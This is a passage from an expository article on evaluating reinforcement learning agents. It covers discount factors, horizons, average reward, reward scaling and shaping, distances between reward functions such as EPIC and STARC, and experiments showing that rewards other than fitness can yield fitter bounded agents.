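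A drawback of bootstrapping is that each estimate inherits the errors of the next. If the critic makes the same small error e at every step, the errors add up to e/(1 − γ), which is 100e for γ = 0.99 and 1,000e for γ = 0.999. An agent that plans with a learned model has a similar problem, since its prediction for step 50 depends on 49 earlier predictions. A discount gives less weight to distant predictions, which are the least reliable. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a 2009 finding by Petrik and Scherrer that a lower discount factor can be advisable when such approximation errors are large. It also studies the benefit of a lower γ when data are limited, but notes that a low γ has done harm in other settings.

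Zhang and colleagues also found a mismatch in the opposite direction. They scored agents by discounted return and compared standard PPO, which leaves the discount out of the actor's updates, with a version that puts it back as the theory requires. Standard PPO scored higher in 8 of 12 tasks. They attributed this to its extra training on late steps, which helps the network learn useful features. When they reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, so that late experience became misleading, the theoretically correct version did much better in 10 of the 12 tasks.

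### The same agents under two evaluation discounts

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues found both effects in one set of experiments, reported in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022). In their PointTSP task, a simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones. It gets 1 point per zone and, if it visits them all, 0.01 points for each step left over. In TimedTSP, every zone also has a deadline, and the episode ends as soon as the robot misses a deadline. In a third task, ColourMatch, the robot must make six zones the same colour.

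The team first trained standard PPO with γ set to 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Lower discount factors gave higher undiscounted returns in all three tasks. They also ran fixed policies repeatedly from the same starting positions. Without a discount, the variance of the return rose steeply with episode length.

They then modified PPO so that the critic predicted the variance of the return as well as its mean, and learned more cautiously where the variance was high. This made undiscounted training work much better. A third agent used a hand-designed hierarchy in which one policy picked the next zone, aiming for undiscounted reward, and another steered towards it. The team scored 500 episodes of each agent with both values of γ_eval:

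| Agent | PointTSP, γ_eval = 0.99 | PointTSP, γ_eval = 1 | TimedTSP, γ_eval = 0.99 | TimedTSP, γ_eval = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, trained with γ = 0.99 | 1.13 | 23.48 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO, trained with γ = 1 | 0.66 | 23.36 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Hierarchy, trained with γ = 1 | 0.81 | 24.24 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

In TimedTSP, standard PPO has the highest discounted return and the lowest undiscounted return. Both returns are computed from the same episodes with the same reward function, so the evaluation discount alone reverses the order. The robots' behaviour in one difficult layout, where two zones were about to expire, shows why. The robots trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed. Those trained using modified PPO without a discount went straight to the two urgent zones.

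In ColourMatch, the hierarchy beat standard PPO by both measures. Its results don't isolate the effect of the discount, though, because its designers also specified which decisions mattered. The comparison with modified PPO isolates that effect better, since the same modification brought no benefit when the team trained with γ = 0.99.

Later studies have found a similar trade-off. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for four algorithms in 15 robot tasks with no fixed end, and most results got worse. In one version of the Humanoid task, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over a random policy. The main exception was a swimming robot task, where two of the algorithms improved by about 700%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), larger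 discount factors also helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a large amount shared by every state's value. In an endless task, this amount is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. If the average is 5, the shared amount is 500 for γ = 0.99 and 5,000 for γ = 0.999. Only the differences between states help the agent choose, and small errors in estimating such a large number can hide them. One remedy, *reward centering*, subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. It improved or maintained performance in all their tasks, but performance still fell somewhat when γ was very high.

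*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) also examines the actor-critic mismatch. It proves that, for some simple kinds of policy, updates that leave out the actor's discount still reach the best discounted return. For more general policies, it gives an error bound that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

### Where the sum stops

The undiscounted sum weights every step equally up to the evaluator's time limit and ignores every step after it. The limit therefore has some of the same effect as a discount. In the choice between 12 points and 100, a 10-step limit would reduce the second option to 10 points, making it worse than the first. With a limit of 13 steps or more, the second option would be better.

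Castro notes that Atari experiments range from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and that the ranking of algorithms can depend heavily on the length. Castro recommends that researchers state the length and explain how it relates to their question.

Undiscounted return can also rank agents differently depending on whether the sum continues after a reset. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. Whenever it was about to fall, the simulator put it back at the start with a 10-point penalty. Some robots learned to maximise reward up to the first reset, and others learned to count the reward after resets as well. The team then ran both groups for 10,000 steps. With the SAC algorithm, the first group averaged 6.16 points per step and 1.4 resets, or about one reset every 7,000 steps. The second averaged 8.01 points per step and 163.5 resets, or about one every 60 steps. The second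 group therefore had the higher return over the whole run, but the first would have had a far higher return if the sum had stopped at the first reset.

In tasks with no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock, good and bad agents can both have infinite undiscounted totals. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) uses the standard alternative, which is the average reward per step over the long run:

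average reward = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows

The average reward per time step can be finite even when the total is infinite. When agents have lifetimes of the same finite length, the average ranks them in the same order as the undiscounted sum.

A discounted score is always finite, even for endless tasks, but it depends on where the agent starts. An evaluator could avoid this by averaging the discounted value over the states that the policy visits in the long run, but the result equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so changing γ would rescale every score and leave the ranking the same. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds a more basic objection from earlier work, that discounting in endless tasks is incompatible with function approximation, the use of neural networks and similar methods to estimate values. Wan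 and colleagues nevertheless got useful policies from discounted training with neural networks, and scored them by average reward.

Reward from any finite period does not affect the long-run average, so an agent that needs a million steps to learn a task gets the same score as one that needs ten, if they end up equally good. An evaluator who cares about the learning period has to use a finite lifetime.

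Averages can also mislead when agents work at different speeds. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo imagines students who do exercises for half an hour. One gets 4 out of 5 right, while another answers 5,000 at random and gets 50 right. The guesser has the higher total but the lower average.

An agent that can stop whenever it likes can raise its average reward by choosing when to stop. Suppose it guesses at random, gains or loses 1 point each time, and stops once it is ahead. Its expected average is 0.58, although the expected reward of a random guess is 0. Hernández-Orallo corrects for this by counting fewer of the agent's actions the longer it has been idle. If it took 100 actions in the first 10 seconds and then stopped, the score after 20 seconds would use only the first 50 actions, and the score after 100 seconds only the first 10. In the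 long run, stopping early no longer gives a random agent a positive score.

### When earlier reward is worth more

So far the discount has been a training aid that distorts the goal, but some goals include a preference for early reward. Money received today can earn interest, and in a growing population early offspring contribute more to later generations than late ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task. When the task includes such a preference, γ_eval should be below 1, and the undiscounted sum distorts the goal.

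Many tasks give a single reward for success. An agent that gets 1 point for reaching a goal has an undiscounted return of 1 whether it takes 10 steps or 900. A discount reduces the value of later success, so it favors faster success. But it may also lead the agent to accept a lower chance of success in exchange for speed, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows for episodes that end early. Someone who cares only about the probability of success can set γ to 1, and the return will still be finite.

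Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to language models that solve mathematics problems. The model gets 1 point for a correct final answer, so its expected undiscounted return is its accuracy. Long reasoning costs time and computing power, however, so the researchers discounted the point according to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning. When γ is close to 1, the expected discounted return is approximately

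p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of a successful attempt. If γ is close enough to 1, p decides which policy is best and L only breaks ties.

Even a discount factor close to 1 can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time using 100 tokens and another succeeds 92% of the time using 300. With γ = 0.9999, their discounted returns are about 0.891 and 0.893, so the more accurate policy ranks higher. With γ = 0.999, they are about 0.815 and 0.682, so the policy that uses fewer tokens ranks higher.

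Ayoub and colleagues picked the discount that gave the shortest answers without reducing accuracy in training, then tested the models on separate problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the discount shortened the average response of a version of Qwen2.5 from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, the average response fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. Stronger discounts on a smaller model shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy.

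A designer can also reward speed directly in the reward function and leave the sum undiscounted, as Li and colleagues did with their 0.01 points for each remaining step. In PointTSP, finishing 100 steps sooner is then worth 1 point, regardless of when the agent finishes. With a discount, the value of saving 100 steps depends on γ, on the size of the rewards and on how late they arrive, so it is harder to tell how much success the agent will give up for speed.

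## Why returns under different reward functions cannot be ranked against each other

In the world with many empty boxes, Agents A, B and C had returns of 40, 100 and 410 under their own reward functions, but C ate the fewest meals. In general, returns under different reward functions cannot be converted into a common unit the way prices in different currencies can. A designer can change the reward function in ways that raise or lower an agent's return without changing its behaviour, but other changes that look just as harmless also alter which behaviour is best.

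### Multiplying the reward by ten

Agent A gets a reward of 1 for each meal. If its designer raises that to 10 and it still eats 40 meals, its own return rises from 40 to 400. Its return was the lowest of the three and is now almost equal to C's, but its fitness is still 40 meals.

With Q-learning, A would behave the same way. If all its estimates start at zero, each one is always ten times what it would have been, so the same action always has the highest estimate. Algorithms that use neural networks are less predictable, because some of their parts, such as limits on update size, do not grow with the reward. Bates and colleagues warn that the size and sign of rewards can strongly affect learning even when they do not change the best policy.

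### Adding a constant to every step

A designer can also add a constant c to the reward on every step, which adds cT to the return over T steps. Over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, a constant of 0.01 raises Agent A's return from 40 to 140 and puts it ahead of B. As in the box world, adding the constant doesn't change the order of agents that share a reward function and live equally long.

Bates and colleagues took the reward that gives 1 for every step that ends with a clean network and subtracted 1 from it at every step, so that a clean network was worth 0 and any other network was worth −1. In a network of ten machines, with the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs with each version produced the best possible defence. That defence earns 100 points per episode under the original reward and 0 under the shifted one.

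The constant matters more when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent can walk 20 steps to a meal that earns 10 points and ends the episode. It can also leave through a trapdoor after one step and get nothing, or wander until the episode stops at 100 steps.

| Constant per step | Meal (20 steps) | Trapdoor (1 step) | Wandering (100 steps) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
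| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Meal |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0.2 | 20 | Wandering |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | −100 | Trapdoor |

The meal remains the best option only while c is between about −0.53 and 0.125. Designers often deduct a little reward on every step to make an agent hurry, but if they deduct too much, the agent does best by giving up.

If the rewards never stop and γ is below 1, adding a constant c to every reward changes the discounted return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. The best policy can change if episodes can end and the constant is no longer added after they do.

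### Potential-based shaping

The extra rewards that designers add to guide a learning agent can backfire, as the reward for opening boxes did with Agent C. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to add them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with higher numbers for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

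γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent gains by moving to a better state and loses by moving back.

Over n steps that take the agent from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), the first term shrinks to zero as n grows and the second depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the discounted return of every policy by the same amount. If episodes can end, the designer should give the final states a potential of zero, so that the first term disappears there too.

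The undiscounted sum of the same extra rewards does not cancel:

γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The potential of each intermediate state now appears once with weight γ and once with weight −1, so each one adds −(1 − γ)Φ to the sum.

This leftover can be large. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer gives a potential of 10 to every square in the room with the food, and 0 to every other square. One agent starts outside, spends 1,000 steps in the room, eats 60 meals worth 1 point each and walks out. A second agent never enters and eats nothing. Shaping doesn't change either agent's discounted return, because both start and finish on squares with zero potential. But it subtracts 0.01 × 10 × 1,000 = 100 points from the first agent's undiscounted return, which falls from 60 to −40, below the second agent's unchanged return of 0.

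Both agents had the same reward function, but the evaluator ranked them wrongly by comparing undiscounted returns when the shaping was designed for discounted returns. Training on the shaped reward but leaving the shaping out of the reported total fixes this.

Adding a constant c to the reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.99, a potential of −100c in every state adds c to the reward on each step. Gleave and colleagues note that this works only with discounting. When γ is 1, a constant potential cancels out.

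### When two reward functions rank every policy alike

For discounted returns there is an exact condition, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take from earlier work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. It applies to a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, a fixed distribution of starting states and a fixed γ below 1. Two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

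- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential-based shaping
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average for any state and action.

Suppose a box holds food half the time. One reward function gives 2 for opening a full box and 0 for opening an empty one, while another gives 1 for opening either. The average reward for opening a box is 1 in both cases, so each policy has the same expected return under both functions. The same history can still have different returns. If an agent opens ten boxes and finds food in eight, its return is 16 under the first function and 10 under the second.

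Gleave and colleagues set a stricter test, which two reward functions pass if they have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Scaling a reward function or adding potential-based shaping to it passes this test. Adding any other reward fails it, because for some original reward function and some environment, the addition replaces all the best policies with different ones.

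Two agents' returns under their own reward functions are not comparable, even when both functions rank every policy the same way. If one agent gets 1 per meal and eats 60 meals, while another gets 10 per meal and eats 10 meals, applying either reward function to both agents ranks the first higher. But their own returns are 60 and 100, so comparing those returns ranks the second higher.

Agents' own returns can rank them correctly whatever they do only if their reward functions add up to the same total on every history the agents could produce. This is because two agents with identical histories have equal fitness, so their returns must be equal too. If the totals always match, the evaluator is applying a single score to both agents.

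### Five reward functions for a network

In the network defence study, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents with each of five reward functions in each setting, and tested every final policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. For each step, they counted the captured machines both during the step and at its end, and used the larger number. They did this because the defender may recover a captured machine within the same step, and a reward calculated at the end of the step would miss the capture.

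In the simplest setting, the attacker moved first and the defender could only scan the network or restore a machine. These are the averages over networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines:

| Reward on each step | Mean own return | Machines held (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is clean | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| +1 if clean, −1 if the attacker holds every machine | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 if the attacker holds every machine | −10.8 | 8.0 |
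| −1 for each machine held | −646.9 | 3.2 |
| −1 for each machine held, plus charges for the defender's actions | −662.4 | 3.8 |

Agents that lost a point only when the attacker held every machine scored 636 points higher than agents that lost a point for each machine the attacker held, but they let the attacker hold two and a half times as many machines. Their reward function does not penalize losing 49 of 50 machines. The agents in the top two rows did as well as any agent could, because the attacker attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds.

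Some of the returns do not fit the reward rules. If the attacker held 3.2 machines on average, a penalty of one point per machine should total at most 320 points over 100 steps, about half the reported loss. An agent that restricts the attacker to 0.9 machines must end practically every step with a clean network, so the agents in the second row should have earned about 100 points, not 75. The two columns may come from different episodes, or Bates and colleagues may have averaged them differently. The table also gives the agents in the last row a score of 17.0 when the order of play is random, but another table in the paper lists 12.97. These discrepancies do not make the ranking by own return valid, because even a loss of 320 points would be far worse than −10.8.

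Averaging over network sizes causes a further problem, because the largest networks can dominate the average return under a penalty of one point per machine. That penalty can reach 200 points per episode in a network of two machines and 5,000 in a network of 50, whereas the all-or-nothing penalty can never exceed 100. The average number of machines the attacker held also depends heavily on the largest network, which accounts for about half of both the 8.0 and the 3.2. But the agents with the per-machine penalty did better at each size that the paper reports separately. The attacker held 1.57 machines against them in the ten-machine network and 7.68 in the 50-machine network, compared with 6.15 and 19.72 against the agents with the all-or-nothing penalty.

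### Six reward functions for a power grid

Agents that perform about equally well can also have very different returns when each is scored by its own reward function. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) trained agents to keep a simulated grid of 14 substations running by changing how the lines connect. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, they compared six reward functions, with five training runs for each. One depended on the spare capacity of the lines. Another added a bonus of 500 for finishing the episode and a penalty of 300 for a blackout, and a third gave a constant reward.

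The agents' mean episode rewards were very different, but they all kept the grid running for 84% to 89% of the time steps. A baseline that did nothing kept it running for 21%. Agents trained with the constant reward, which contains no information about the state of the lines, kept it running for 88%.

The choice of reward function can still matter. When van der Sar and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that attacked power lines and then tested them without the opponent, survival ranged from 45% to 74%, depending on the reward function.

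They point out that almost every paper uses its own reward, so researchers who want to compare their agent with one from another paper usually have to rerun that agent. They suggest plotting survival time instead of return, but survival time ignores the cost of the agent's actions. Researchers built many of these agents for a competition with a fixed score that includes costs. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0 and finishing safely scores 80.

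### Scoring every agent under every reward

Which agent ranks first can depend on the fixed score used to compare them. Bates and colleagues also trained agents on a more realistic simulated company network, whose standard reward deducts 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts an important server. When they scored all the agents with that reward, the agents trained on it came first, averaging −0.99 per step, and those trained only to keep the network clean came third, averaging −1.37. The agents trained only to keep the network clean came first when ranked by the number of machines the attacker held, with 1.29 against 1.41 for those trained on the standard reward, but they let the attacker disrupt the server more often.

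*Cross-evaluation* compares policies under all of the reward functions instead of choosing one. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses it to search for useful reward functions. As in *Eureka*, a language model writes the reward functions, and each one is used to train a separate policy. The system then runs every policy and adds up its rewards under every reward function. The results form a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each reward function. Training uses a discount factor but the evaluation doesn't, so each entry is an average undiscounted return.

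Here is the matrix for Agents A, B and C, with rescaled values in brackets. The last row is for an invented random policy that eats 5 meals and opens 30 boxes.

| Policy | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 (0.60) | 50 (0) | 90 (0) |
| Agent B | 60 (1) | 100 (1) | 260 (0.53) |
| Agent C | 10 (0) | 90 (0.80) | 410 (1) |
| Random | 5 | 11 | 35 |

The agents' returns under their own reward functions (40, 100 and 410) lie on the diagonal, so ranking the agents by these returns compares numbers from three different columns. Comparisons within a column are fair because every number there comes from the same reward function.

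Bolouri and colleagues rescale each column so that the worst trained policy gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled value = (return − lowest in column) / (highest in column − lowest in column)

Rescaling each column of returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 removes the effect of multiplying a reward by ten. It also removes the effect of adding a constant to the reward at every step, if all the episodes are equally long. But it does not remove the term that shaping leaves in the undiscounted return, which depends on where each agent spent its time. It can also exaggerate trivial differences, since returns of 100 and 100.1 would become 0 and 1 if they were the lowest and highest in the column.

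The system keeps a policy and its reward function only if the policy has the highest return in its own column and beats the random policy there. B and C pass. A beats the random policy but fails because its reward function counts only meals, and B eats more of them. If fitness is the number of meals, the system has discarded the only reward function that measures it and kept the agent that ate the least.

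For Bolouri and colleagues this is reasonable, because they want a varied collection of behaviours that agents can learn in a limited time. Similarly, in one of their runs, where agents arranged playing cards, a policy trained on a reward called "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" beat several specialists at their own objectives and eliminated them. The population shrank until the language model wrote new reward functions.

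An agent's average across its row depends on which reward functions are in the matrix, so it is not a measure of overall quality. The current averages are 0.84 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.20 for A. If the evaluator adds columns for two reward functions that count only opened boxes, one giving 1 per box and the other 10, the new columns are identical after rescaling. C's average rises to 0.76 and B's falls to 0.68, although no agent's behaviour has changed. The rescaled values also depend on which agents are in the matrix. Without C, for example, A's score in its own column would drop from 0.60 to 0.

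The matrix shows that B is better than A under all three reward functions, and that B and C do well at different things. Whether B is better than C depends on whether meals or boxes matter more, which we can decide only by using an outside standard.

Bolouri and colleagues report that their method produced more varied behaviour than two simpler methods, scoring 0.38 for diversity against 0.22 and 0.16. But each score was calculated from a different set of reward functions, because each method wrote its own. They therefore chose ten card tasks before the search began and tested all three methods on them. For each method, they froze 15 policies and trained a controller for 10,000 episodes to switch between them. They compared the controller with a policy trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. The controller won 62% of the comparisons when it used policies from their method, and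 53% and 47% when it used policies from the other two. Unlike the diversity scores, these percentages can be compared across methods because all three faced the same tasks, though each method had only three runs.

### Distances between reward functions

To check how close a reward function learned from human data is to the true one, researchers usually train an agent on the learned function and score it with the true one. Gleave and colleagues explain how this test can mislead. The agent may score badly because its training failed, even though the learned function is right, or score well even though the function is wrong. In their example, a user ranks three states and the learned function swaps the bottom two. The agent still goes to the best state and passes the test, but if that state later becomes unreachable, it will go to the worst one.

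The numerical gap between two reward functions doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward function by a large number creates a huge gap between it and the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues therefore propose the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC. It first removes any shaping, by replacing the reward R for taking action a in state s and reaching s′ with

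R(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′, X, S′) − R(s, X, S′) − γR(S, X, S′)]

Here X is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently of each other. The terms in the average contain the same potentials as the original reward, with opposite signs, so the potentials cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions (moves from one state to the next). The distance is

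√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that scaling, constant shifts and shaping leave this distance unchanged.

A rough example uses only the correlation step and a collection with equal numbers of meals, box openings and other steps. The reward functions of A and B are then 0.09 apart, and those of A and C are 0.5 apart. If 98% of the steps are neither meals nor box openings, and the rest are split equally between the two, the distance between A and C falls to 0.39. The result therefore depends on which transitions the evaluator includes.

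EPIC also limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. Measured by discounted return under the right function, the loss is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the right function's rewards, and K shows how badly the chosen transitions cover those that the two best policies lead to. K is 1 at best. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 16 times the size of the rewards. But if the evaluator gives equal weight to every conceivable transition in a world with 100 states and four actions, K could be as high as 40,000, and the bound would be useless unless the distance were minute.

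Many of the transitions EPIC uses are impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function's training data contain no such event, so its value there is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose plausible next states. In two simulated tasks, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did when the reward functions were learned. However, the result may not hold if the environment changes, and Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a bound on the loss.

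Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances also use the environment. Each one removes shaping and the redistribution of reward among outcomes from both reward functions, divides each by the size of what remains, and measures the gap between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way in that environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and that any other distance with both limits must agree with theirs up to constant factors. Their upper limit covers any pair of policies, whereas EPIC's covers only the best ones, and EPIC has neither limit under their definition of loss.

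A newer measure compares rankings directly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) takes pairs of histories that a person has ranked and counts how often the returns under a reward function and discount factor agree. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

The histories of A, B and C form three pairs. If the person prefers more meals and the returns are undiscounted, A's reward function scores 1, B's scores 1/3 and C's scores −1/3. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same coefficient to compare learned reward functions with a true one. It does not train policies to test the learned functions, which would take a lot of resources, and its stated aim is aligned reward functions "rather than reward functions that can train policies".

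An evaluator can't use any of these measures to rank agents. Two agents trained on the same reward function are at distance zero, even if one has learned the task and the other nothing. A distance of zero doesn't make returns comparable either. EPIC assigns a distance of zero to the shaped and unshaped rewards in the food-room example, although the same 60 meals were worth −40 points under one and 60 under the other. If the true objective is the number of meals, only A's reward function matches it perfectly, yet A ate 40 meals and B ate 60.

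## Why an agent rewarded only for fitness can end up less fit

In the example of agents A and B, the agent rewarded only for fitness ends up less fit. The example is invented, but researchers have measured much larger gaps of the same kind in experiments.

### The argument

The explanation has four steps:

1. The designer wants the agent to achieve as much fitness as possible.
2. The agent is bounded, meaning that its lifetime, memory, model of the world or computing power is too limited for it to find the best policy.
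3. The reward function defines what the agent should accumulate, but it also determines what the agent learns from each step. It therefore affects which policy the agent reaches before it runs out of time or computing power.
4. The reward function that leads this agent to the most fitness may therefore reward something other than fitness.

By definition, the optimal reward function cannot do worse than the fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates. But the two may do equally well, in which case the fitness-based reward is also optimal. Only experiments can show how often another reward function does better, and by how much.

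The definition concerns the best reward function in the set, which a real search may not find. A designer who estimates fitness from a few training runs may pick one that is worse than the fitness-based reward.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) makes the third step explicit. It uses one reward function to guide the agent and another to evaluate it, because the best function for one purpose may be poor for the other.

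### A reward for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the argument in the box world with their search over 54,000 reward functions. Each function assigned a reward to each combination of the agent's hunger and the condition of the two boxes, but could not depend on the agent's location. The boxes were in two randomly chosen corners for the agent's whole life. A reward function could therefore encourage opening boxes wherever they were, but the agent had to learn the route to them.

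There were two versions of the experiment. In the constant condition, closed boxes always held food and the agent lived for 10,000 steps. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. In both conditions, agents with the best reward function ate more than agents with the best fitness-based one, averaged over 200 sampled environments. These are the rewards that the search found:

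| Condition | Reward function | Just eaten | Hungry, a box half-open | Hungry, no box half-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Best | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Constant | Best fitness-based | 0.7 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Step | Best | 0.3 or 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Step | Best fitness-based | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only on the step after the agent opens it, so the fourth column is in effect a reward for opening boxes. In the step condition, this reward is a smaller penalty instead of a bonus, but a hungry agent still does better by opening a box than by doing anything else. Singh and colleagues found this reward through a search that scored each candidate only by the number of meals, not by whether it encouraged opening boxes.

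The step condition shows most clearly why the best reward function helps. With the fitness-based reward, the agent gets −0.01 on every step of the first half, whatever it does. All its estimates drift towards −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1 and contain no information about the boxes. With the best reward function, the agent learns during this time where the boxes are and how to reach them, so it can start eating as soon as the food appears.

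Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, and the walk between the boxes usually takes less time than that. Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but, much like Agent C, did not stop to eat.

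Even reward functions that express the same goal can lead to different fitness. The best fitness-based reward in the constant condition gives −0.005 for each step without a meal, so an agent that never eats has a discounted return of −0.5. Its estimates start near zero, so each action it tries soon has a lower estimate than the untried ones, and it ends up trying them all. If the reward for a step without a meal is 0, the estimates hardly change until the first meal. The best reward function far outperformed the best fitness-based reward of this simpler kind, and Singh and colleagues presume this was because the simpler reward does not encourage exploration in the same way.

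### Stuck in an empty corridor

Their second experiment produced a far larger gap. The world is a three-by-three grid in which walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from that square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This agent plans instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and treats those frequencies as probabilities. At every step it works out the best policy for that model and follows it, choosing at random only when several actions have exactly the same value. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, again averaged over 200 environments, the results were:

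| Reward function | Mean number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Fitness-based (1 for eating, 0 otherwise) | 1.1 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward typically eats one worm and then gets stuck, as follows:

1. At first the model contains no food, so all actions look equally good and the agent wanders at random. Eventually it comes to the end of the right corridor and eats the worm.
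2. The model now includes the fact that moving into that square once led to a worm. The next worm is in a different corridor, but the agent cannot see it and the model has no record of food there.
3. The agent leaves the square and comes back. It finds nothing, so the estimated chance of finding a worm there falls, but it never reaches zero. After one success and 99 failures it is still 1 in 100.
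4. According to the model, the chance of finding food in the other corridors is zero. A small chance is better than none, so the agent keeps returning to the same square for the rest of its life.

The worm is never where the agent last ate, so an agent that remembered its last meal would look elsewhere. But this agent's model uses only the current observation, which doesn't include where the agent last ate. Acting at random works much better because the agent keeps visiting the other corridors.

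The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found is

0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after 2 steps earns about 0.49, and repeating it after 50 steps earns about 0.97. The agent therefore tours all three corridors and eats the worms that it finds on the way. Its model is just as wrong as before, but the reward for doing something different outweighs the imaginary food.

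This agent's 408.7 meals contribute very little to its own return, about 60 points in total, and the rest comes from novelty. Without the small reward for eating, though, it would eat only by accident while exploring.

The best reward led to about 376 times as many meals as the fitness-based reward, but the ratio is this large mostly because the fitness-rewarded agent did so badly. The best reward led to a little under seven times as many meals as random behaviour.

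### Which limits create the gap

An agent with no limits would reach the highest possible fitness if its designer rewarded it for fitness. Sorg used variants of the corridor world and a few other worlds to investigate which limits can make an agent fitter under a different reward function.

Sorg first limited planning depth, letting the agent see the worm but look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The most distant meal requires a plan of 8 steps, so an agent that looks 4 steps ahead often finds no food in any of its plans. With the fitness-based reward, it then has no reason to prefer one direction over another. The reward for novelty makes it explore systematically until a worm is within range.

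With a planning depth of 0, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. With a depth of 8 or more, it behaved optimally with the fitness-based reward, so no other reward did better. The gap between the best reward and the fitness-based reward was widest at depths in between. At some depths, changing the reward helped as much as letting the agent plan two steps further ahead.

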